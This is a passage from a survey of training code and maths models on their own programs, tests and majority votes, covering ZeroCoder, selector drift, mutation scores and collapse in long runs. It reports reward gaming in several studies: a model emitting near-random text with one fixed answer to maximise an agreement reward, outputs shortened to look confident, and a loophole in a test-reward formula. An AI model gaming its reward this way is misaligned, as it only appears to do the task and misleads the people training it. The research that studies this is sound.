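Training against an opponent helped ATGen's tester, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for more of the improvement. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 37.0% of tests were valid and exposed a bug, compared with 34.0% when the set of buggy programs did not change during training. For UTGen, an earlier tester of the same size trained on examples, the figure was 16.2%.

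### Difficult inputs have difficult answers

ATGen also shows what a tester loses by having to work out the expected outputs itself. Li, Dai and colleagues counted how many of the tester's inputs would expose a bug if the reference solution supplied those outputs. They tried this with different rewards, using a fixed set of buggy programs.

| Tester's reward | Valid tests | Inputs that expose a bug with the right answer | Valid tests that expose a bug |
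|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, plus inputs that could expose a bug | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only valid tests that expose a bug | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

The first tester found much better inputs but got more of the answers wrong, so both testers produced about the same share of usable tests. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases that are also hard for the tester. If the reference solution had supplied the answers, the first tester's inputs would have been more than twice as useful.

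In the selection rule, training a tester to find harder inputs lowers p_01, because fewer wrong programs pass its valid tests. But it can also lower p_u, so μ may not improve. Li, Dai and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they raised the limit on the system's search for difficult buggy programs from 10 to 30 attempts. The share of inputs that could expose a bug rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the share of valid tests fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

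### Filtering tests by how many programs pass

EvolveCoder has no reference solution to catch wrong answers. The original problems had solutions, but GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the problems and wrote about 20 new tests for each. Eight language models then wrote eight programs each, and the system used the results from these 64 programs to filter the tests. It dropped any test that fewer than 10% of the programs passed, on the theory that the expected answer was probably wrong. It also removed many tests with identical results, since they added little.

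With 64 programs, the filter keeps a test only if at least seven of them pass it. It would remove the test that expects 100 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, but it would keep the one that expects 2 if seven programs made that mistake. If only five programs solved a hard problem, the filter would remove a valid test that all the others failed, even though that could be the most useful test available.

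Over three further rounds of writing and filtering, the average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, and the share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. This drop could come from valid tests catching more bugs or from invalid tests rejecting correct programs. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop alone doesn't prove the tests improved and that their method can't guarantee correct answers.

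The training results are better evidence. Qwen3-4B's average score on outside benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 46.6% with the first set of tests and to 49.0% with the final set. The final set therefore appears to have been more useful overall, even if some of its tests were wrong. But the benchmarks don't show how many invalid tests survived, or how much better the coder might have become if all the tests' answers had been correct.

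## 2025 to 2026: Training without a trusted reference

EvolveCoder had no reference solution to check its tests, but the tests stayed the same while the coder trained. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both the programs and the tests, so both change during training. It uses no outside answers, and the model's rewards depend only on the results of running the programs against the tests.

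### Guessing which programs are right

For each problem, ZeroCoder works like this:

1. The model writes eight programs and eight tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a table.
3. A *selector*, which is a rule that uses only this table, guesses which programs are correct.
4. Each selected program earns one point, and the others earn nothing.
5. The system picks one of the selected programs at random. A test earns one point if that program passes it, plus a bonus for catching broken copies of the program. A test that can't run loses a point.
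6. GRPO updates the model on its programs in one training step and on its tests in the next.

Fan and colleagues tried three of other researchers' methods for choosing among finished programs. MaxPass picks the programs that pass the most tests. CodeT groups programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests, then picks the group with the strongest support. B4 works out which combination of correct programs and correct tests would best explain the table of test results. It relies on assumptions, set in advance, about how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests and how strongly to favour large groups that agree.

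Suppose the model writes six programs to compute a median. It also writes four tests, the fourth of which is invalid. In this table, a group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, as in Agent-CoEvo.

| Program returns | Copies | median(1, 2, 3) = 2 | median(5, 9, 7) = 7 | median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | median(6, 2, 8) = 2 | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
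| the median | 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| min(b, max(a, c)) | 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| max(b, min(a, c)) | 1 | pass | fail | pass | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| b | 1 | pass | fail | fail | pass | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The correct programs win easily. Under MaxPass, they would have tied with min(b, max(a, c)), which also passes three tests. Agreement breaks the tie because correct programs all behave alike and these wrong programs differ from one another.

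Suppose four of the six programs and two of the four tests are based on the earlier misreading of "the middle number" as the number in the middle position.

| Program returns | Copies | median(1, 2, 3) = 2 | median(5, 9, 7) = 9 | median(6, 2, 8) = 2 | median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| the median | 2 | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 × 2 = 4 |

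The wrong programs win, and MaxPass would choose them too. Training then makes the model more likely to write these programs and the two invalid tests they pass. The next time the problem comes up, the group of wrong programs will probably be larger.

Before training, Fan and colleagues removed problems whose tables had too little variety for GRPO to learn from. They required a matrix rank of at least 2, which means the programs that pass any tests can't all pass exactly the same tests. This left 990 to 1,396 of the 5,000 problems in the APPS collection, depending on the model. The filter measures variety, not correctness, so it would keep the problem in the second table.

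### Scoring tests on broken programs

Without the bonus in step 5, the tester could earn full marks by writing tests that every program passes. The bonus depends on a *mutation score*. A tool breaks copies of the selected program by making small changes, such as altering a number or an operator. The score is the share of these copies, called *mutants*, that fail the test.

For example, a program might find the median of three numbers by sorting them and returning the second. A mutant might return the third instead. A test with 1, 2, 3 catches the mutant, while a test with 4, 4, 4 doesn't. The system multiplies the mutation score by a weight that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the tester first learns to agree with the selected programs and then to write more demanding tests.

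When Fan and colleagues removed the bonus from the best version of their system, the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above its 34.7% before training. Two smaller models lost about two points each.

However, the mutation score can't correct a wrong selection. If the selected program returns the number in the middle position instead of the median, the invalid test median(6, 2, 8) = 2 gets full marks for rejecting mutants that return 6 or 8. A mutant could even happen to be the correct program, and the tester would earn points for rejecting it.

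### Results on the 7-billion-parameter coder

Fan and colleagues compared ZeroCoder with two simpler methods that trained the model only as a coder. One used a fixed set of tests that the model had written before training, and the other had the model write new tests throughout training. The first column of figures is an average over four programming benchmarks, one of which is split into three levels of difficulty. The other two columns describe the model's tests on LiveCodeBench.

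| Training | Coding score | Valid tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 84.4% | 6.2% |
| Coder only, fixed tests | 31.1% | 87.0% | 7.7% |
| Coder only, fresh tests | 32.9% | 88.9% | 7.4% |
| ZeroCoder, MaxPass | 35.1% | 74.1% | 18.9% |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT | 36.3% | 91.3% | 15.2% |
| ZeroCoder, B4, first setting | 39.8% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| ZeroCoder, B4, second setting | 36.3% | 68.4% | 20.1% |
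| ZeroCoder, recalibrated B4 with ten labelled problems | 42.2% | 85.8% | 18.0% |

In relative terms, fixed tests lowered the coding score by 10.4% and fresh tests by 5.2%, while co-training raised it by up to 14.5%. Nearly all of the 10.4% loss comes from the easiest and hardest APPS problems, where the model solved only 13 fewer in total, out of 60 test problems at each level.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the coder-only methods failed because tests from an unimproved tester were too weak to separate right programs from wrong ones. The scoring rule may also have contributed. Both methods rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so a single invalid test could deny the reward to all the correct programs. If 84% of tests are valid, a set of eight independent tests is entirely valid only about a quarter of the time. ZeroCoder improved the tester and also replaced this rule with a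 selector, so comparing it with the coder-only methods isn't enough to separate the two effects. The experiment without mutation scores is better evidence that the tests mattered.

The 14.5% figure is also the best of four results. With MaxPass, the gain was only about 1%. Someone without trusted answers could not have known which selector to use.

The effect on tests varied even more between models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote valid LiveCodeBench tests 17.5% of the time before training and at least 64% afterward. Qwen3-4B began at 99.4%, and its test-writing barely changed.

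### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

To check the selectors during training, Fan and colleagues ran the programs selected for 300 problems against the official tests. The share of wrong programs fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this *selector drift*, meaning that as the coder and tester change, a selector's fixed assumptions stop matching them.

B4 shows how this could happen. One of its assumptions concerns how often wrong programs pass invalid tests, which is p_00 in the condition for choosing programs with CURE's tests. A weak coder makes many different mistakes, so p_00 may be low at first. If training removes the scattered mistakes and leaves the shared ones, p_00 rises and the old assumption becomes too optimistic. Fan and colleagues did not measure p_00 during training, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

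The remedy uses ten problems with known solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. The system then tries 80 settings of B4 and keeps the one that most often selects a correct program. The ten problems also provide ordinary rewards based on their correct answers. Using 50 or 100 problems instead worked about equally well, and this recalibration took only 2% of the computing time.

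This raised the coding score of the 7B model to 42.2%, a relative gain of 21.6%. Training with the solutions and tests for the whole dataset reached 43.2%. On all three models, the recalibrated selector beat every fixed selector that used the same ten problems for rewards.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Giving the ten labelled problems to B4 in its first setting, without recalibration, lowered the score from 39.8% to 37.1%. Ten correct sets of rewards should do little harm, so scores may vary by a few points between runs. A setting can also get only eleven possible scores on ten problems, so many of the 80 settings must tie. Still, the result suggests that a very small trusted reference can help check the selector, even when it is far too small to train the coder.

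### Testers that became more aggressive but less accurate

On LiveCodeBench, after three of the four label-free runs, the 7B model's tests caught about three times as many mutants but were less often valid. Fan and colleagues do not explain this, but their reward formula may be the reason. A test's reward is its agreement with the selected program plus the weighted mutation score, so a tester can get a higher reward with less agreement if its mutation score rises enough.

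Based on the benchmark figures, with the final weight of 1.5, the untrained tester would earn an average of roughly 0.844 + 1.5 × 0.062 = 0.94, and the least accurate trained tester would earn roughly 0.684 + 1.5 × 0.201 = 0.99. With the starting weight of 1.0, the trained tester would earn 0.89 and the untrained one 0.91. Raising the weight therefore made the trained tester's lower accuracy worthwhile, at least if the selected programs behaved like the benchmark's reference solutions.

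This trade-off resembles the one in ATGEN, where the answers were harder to work out for inputs that exposed more bugs. But it isn't inevitable. With CodeT, the tests became both more accurate and more discriminating, and on the easier MBPP problems none of the four testers became less accurate.

Another loophole in the published formula is that a test doesn't have to pass the selected program before its mutation score counts. Every mutant would fail a test that expects 100 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, so that test could earn 1.5 points by the end, more than a valid test that catches fewer than a third of the mutants. The benchmark results suggest that the software didn't count such tests. Most of the smallest model's tests were invalid before training, but their mutation score was only 3.0%.

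### Selection without training

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between programs and tests without training the model. For each new problem, the model lists possible approaches and the ways they might fail, then writes programs and tests from those ideas. It works out each test's expected answer several times, and the system keeps the test only if most of the answers agree. Over several rounds, the system rewrites programs that fail well-supported tests and replaces tests that don't distinguish between the programs. If several programs are tied at the end, it runs them on random inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs.

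When every program in CoSPlay fails a test, the test may be absurd, or it may correctly check something that all the programs get wrong. CoSPlay therefore replaces the programs that fail every test before it discards any tests, so that a new program has a chance to pass. If none does, CoSPlay eventually discards the test.

On four benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of the programs chosen for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 33.2%. The share of valid tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, partly because the agreement check removes inputs whose answers are hard for the model to predict. The results matched or beat those of the 7B CURE model, which was trained on trusted tests.

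A bad selection here makes the answer to one problem wrong, but the same mistake in training changes the model that writes the next programs and tests.

### Majority votes that end in one answer

The longest experiments with this kind of feedback come from mathematics, where a model can learn from a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the responses that matched the most common answer, whether or not it was right.

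Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On problems from MATH or AIME, training with majority votes worked about as well as training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with correct answers, and then collapsed. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse.

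After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. The votes were then unanimous, so the reward jumped, while the KL divergence rose sharply. This is extreme overoptimisation. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every problem maximises the reward, because the reward depends only on agreement.

ZeroCoder's rewards don't rule out a similar outcome. If every program returned 0 and every test expected 0, the programs and tests would agree perfectly. The tests would also get a full mutation score, because they would catch a mutant that returned 1. Nothing suggests that this happened in Fan's runs.

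Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority votes on several models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Among models used as released, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved, and they did so on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B gained on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

A model's earlier training can change this. Llama-3.2-3B learned from majority votes after Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. It learned most when they also trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't work. The limit therefore seems to come from what the model already knows and how it reasons, not from the Llama or Qwen design.

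Rewarding a model's confidence has worked less well than using votes. Rahman and colleagues found that every run rewarded this way collapsed. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using four measures of confidence as rewards without running the programs. The two best methods peaked after 30 to 50 steps, and all four then levelled off or declined. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, because short answers made the model look more certain. When the reward came from real tests instead, responses were still about 5,300 tokens long.

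### Why wrong votes can still train well

A majority vote returns the model's most common answer, so for a single problem it adds no new information. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on a wrong vote need not make the model worse, because each update combines the effects of many problems and changes weights that all of them share. At the batch sizes they studied, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

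Wrong labels do more harm when their errors point in the same direction. Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and with correct labels each would push the model one unit in the same useful direction, for a total of 256. Now suppose 64 labels are wrong, and each adds an error of one unit. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and leave about √64 = 8 units, or 3% of the useful push. If they all point the same way, they add up to 64 units, or 25%. With four times as many problems and the same share of wrong labels, the first figure falls to 1.6%, but the second stays at 25%.

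In real training, even correct labels for different problems produce updates that share only a small common direction. Wilson and colleagues found that on problems Qwen3-4B-Base's majority usually got right, updates from correct answers had an average alignment of 0.022, where 1 means identical directions. The errors caused by majority votes had an alignment of about 0.0004, close to what random rewards produced.

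They also deliberately added errors to correct labels, either at random or by a shared rule based on response length. The last column compares the direction of the resulting update with the direction correct labels would give. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, apart from sampling error, and a negative value means training would push the model away from the right direction.

| Source of reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Match with correct direction |
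|---|---|---|
| Labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Labels with errors based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Labels with errors based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

So the same number of wrong labels can be almost harmless or very damaging. In the same analysis on five models, majority votes pushed in the correct direction, within the margin of error.

The effect carried over to problems outside the training set. Of the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

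Training on correct answers still gave better results than training on votes. On MATH-500, the majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps on votes and 84.5% after 20 steps on correct answers. The errors from successive steps also tended slightly to build up instead of cancelling.

### When each result applies

The two sets of findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues examined roughly the first 20 steps of training, with large batches, varied problems and a model that already got many answers right. Shafayat and colleagues followed training for hundreds of steps with only 16 problems in each batch. Their model eventually gave the same answer to everything, which is a fully shared error because it pushes the model in the same direction on every problem.

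Votes should therefore work best when the model's mistakes are specific to each problem and the votes come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the right update. Votes should fail when a misconception affects many problems, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. ZeroCoder went through its filtered problems three to five times in 150 steps.

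*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su et al., 2025) found that on DAPO, the most common answer was much less likely to be right when few responses agreed on it. Its method gives such problems less weight, and if the largest group is too small, it penalises all the responses. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 42.2% when trained with plain voting and 51.4% when trained with correct answers. The method removes many unreliable votes, but it can't identify a mistake that most responses share.

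Wilson and colleagues measured only mathematical answers, so it is not known whether any of this extends to programs and tests. Their results do give some reason for caution about ZeroCoder's mutation score, which favours one kind of test on every problem. Rewards that favoured one kind of response on every problem, such as confident ones, gave measurably worse directions than majority votes.

### Filtering the problems or checking the answers

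The models in these experiments answered problems from existing collections. When a model also writes the problems, they may have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one model played two roles. As the proposer, it wrote a Python function and an input, and as the solver, it predicted the output.

They varied the solver's reward and the choice of problems separately. The solver earned its reward either for matching the real program's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. An optional filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program returns a single whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training.

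| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, where many unfiltered programs had no single correct output. In the artificial language, however, rewarding real outputs prevented collapse even without the filter.

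Pu and colleagues found, counterintuitively, that with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. They think that such a proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver could learn to agree with itself more quickly.

The filter is a kind of outside check, since it uses a real Python interpreter. It confirms that a problem has a definite answer without giving that answer to the solver. This suits output prediction, where the program in the question determines the right answer. It would help much less when a model writes a program from a description. For example, if the description asks for the median of three numbers and the model writes min(b, max(a, c)), running it twice on 6, 2, 8 gives 2 both times, but the median is 6.

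### Bugs unlike the ones people make

Even with trusted tests, a model that invents its own exercises can practise the wrong things. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), one model broke correct programs and then repaired them. The correct programs and their tests came from an existing benchmark, so the system could always check whether a repair worked. The model received the highest reward for writing a bug when it could fix that bug in some but not all of its four attempts, a rule much like reduced virulence.

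As intended, the bugs became harder and the model became better at fixing them. However, its success on realistic bugs rose early in training and then declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. Tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make such a mistake.

Choi and colleagues then added 900 example bugs from people and language models. The model practised on some of these directly and earned a small bonus for writing bugs that resembled them. The table shows the share of bugs each version fixed on 127 held-out tasks.

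| Source of the bug | Self-play alone | With example bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a language model's code | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Most of the improvement was on language models' bugs. The gain on human bugs was fewer than two extra tasks. When all the examples were human bugs, the figure for human bugs rose to 67.5%, but the overall average was lower, at 34.4%. Self-play alone still improved the average, which was 25.8% before training. Its performance on human bugs peaked early and then declined.

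### Tests that need no expected answer

Another approach is to look only for failures that can be detected without a trusted answer. In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), one model writes both programs and test inputs meant to make them crash, raise errors or run forever. The model then trains on the programs that survive and on examples of successful and unsuccessful test inputs. Huang and colleagues report gains of 3 to 7 percentage points in single-attempt accuracy over methods in which the model writes complete tests.

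Like Opad's crash checks, this approach can't catch a wrong program that runs normally, so training could reward one that always returns 0. The test inputs must also be valid. If a problem specifies a list with at least one number, a correct program may crash on an empty list, and rewarding only programs that don't crash would wrongly penalise it.

### How long the runs lasted

Most of the encouraging results come from short runs, and the collapses often came later. Step counts are not directly comparable because batches ranged from 8 to 256 problems, so the table also gives the number of steps multiplied by the number of problems per step.

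| Experiment | Reward | Steps | Problems seen, with repeats | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, two best methods | Confidence | 30–50 | 1,920–3,200 | Peak, then levelling off or decline |
| Fan and colleagues | Agreement between programs and tests | 150 | 4,800 | Better than before training |
| Wilson and colleagues | Majority vote | 20 | 5,120 | Better, but behind correct labels |
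| Pu and colleagues, filter on | Agreement | up to 700 | up to 5,600 | Stable |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Majority vote | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | Peak, then collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on science | Majority vote | 500 | 32,000 | Collapse after early gains |

By either measure, ZeroCoder stopped before the point where Shafayat's DAPO run peaked. Its 150 steps also alternated between the two roles, so each role had only about 75 updates. The models, tasks and rewards differ too much to predict whether or when ZeroCoder would collapse. Its results show that a model can make real early gains from its own programs and tests, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens after several hundred steps.

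Damage can also appear so late that a shorter run would miss it. Pu and colleagues kept the filter fully on for 150 steps, then let 5% of the faulty programs through. Accuracy matched the fully filtered run for the next 250 steps, but by step 450 it was 42%, compared with 67%. This was a single run, and it seems at odds with another in which letting 5% through from the start barely reduced accuracy.

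As in competitive co-evolution, the training score gives little warning. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak and suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find it.
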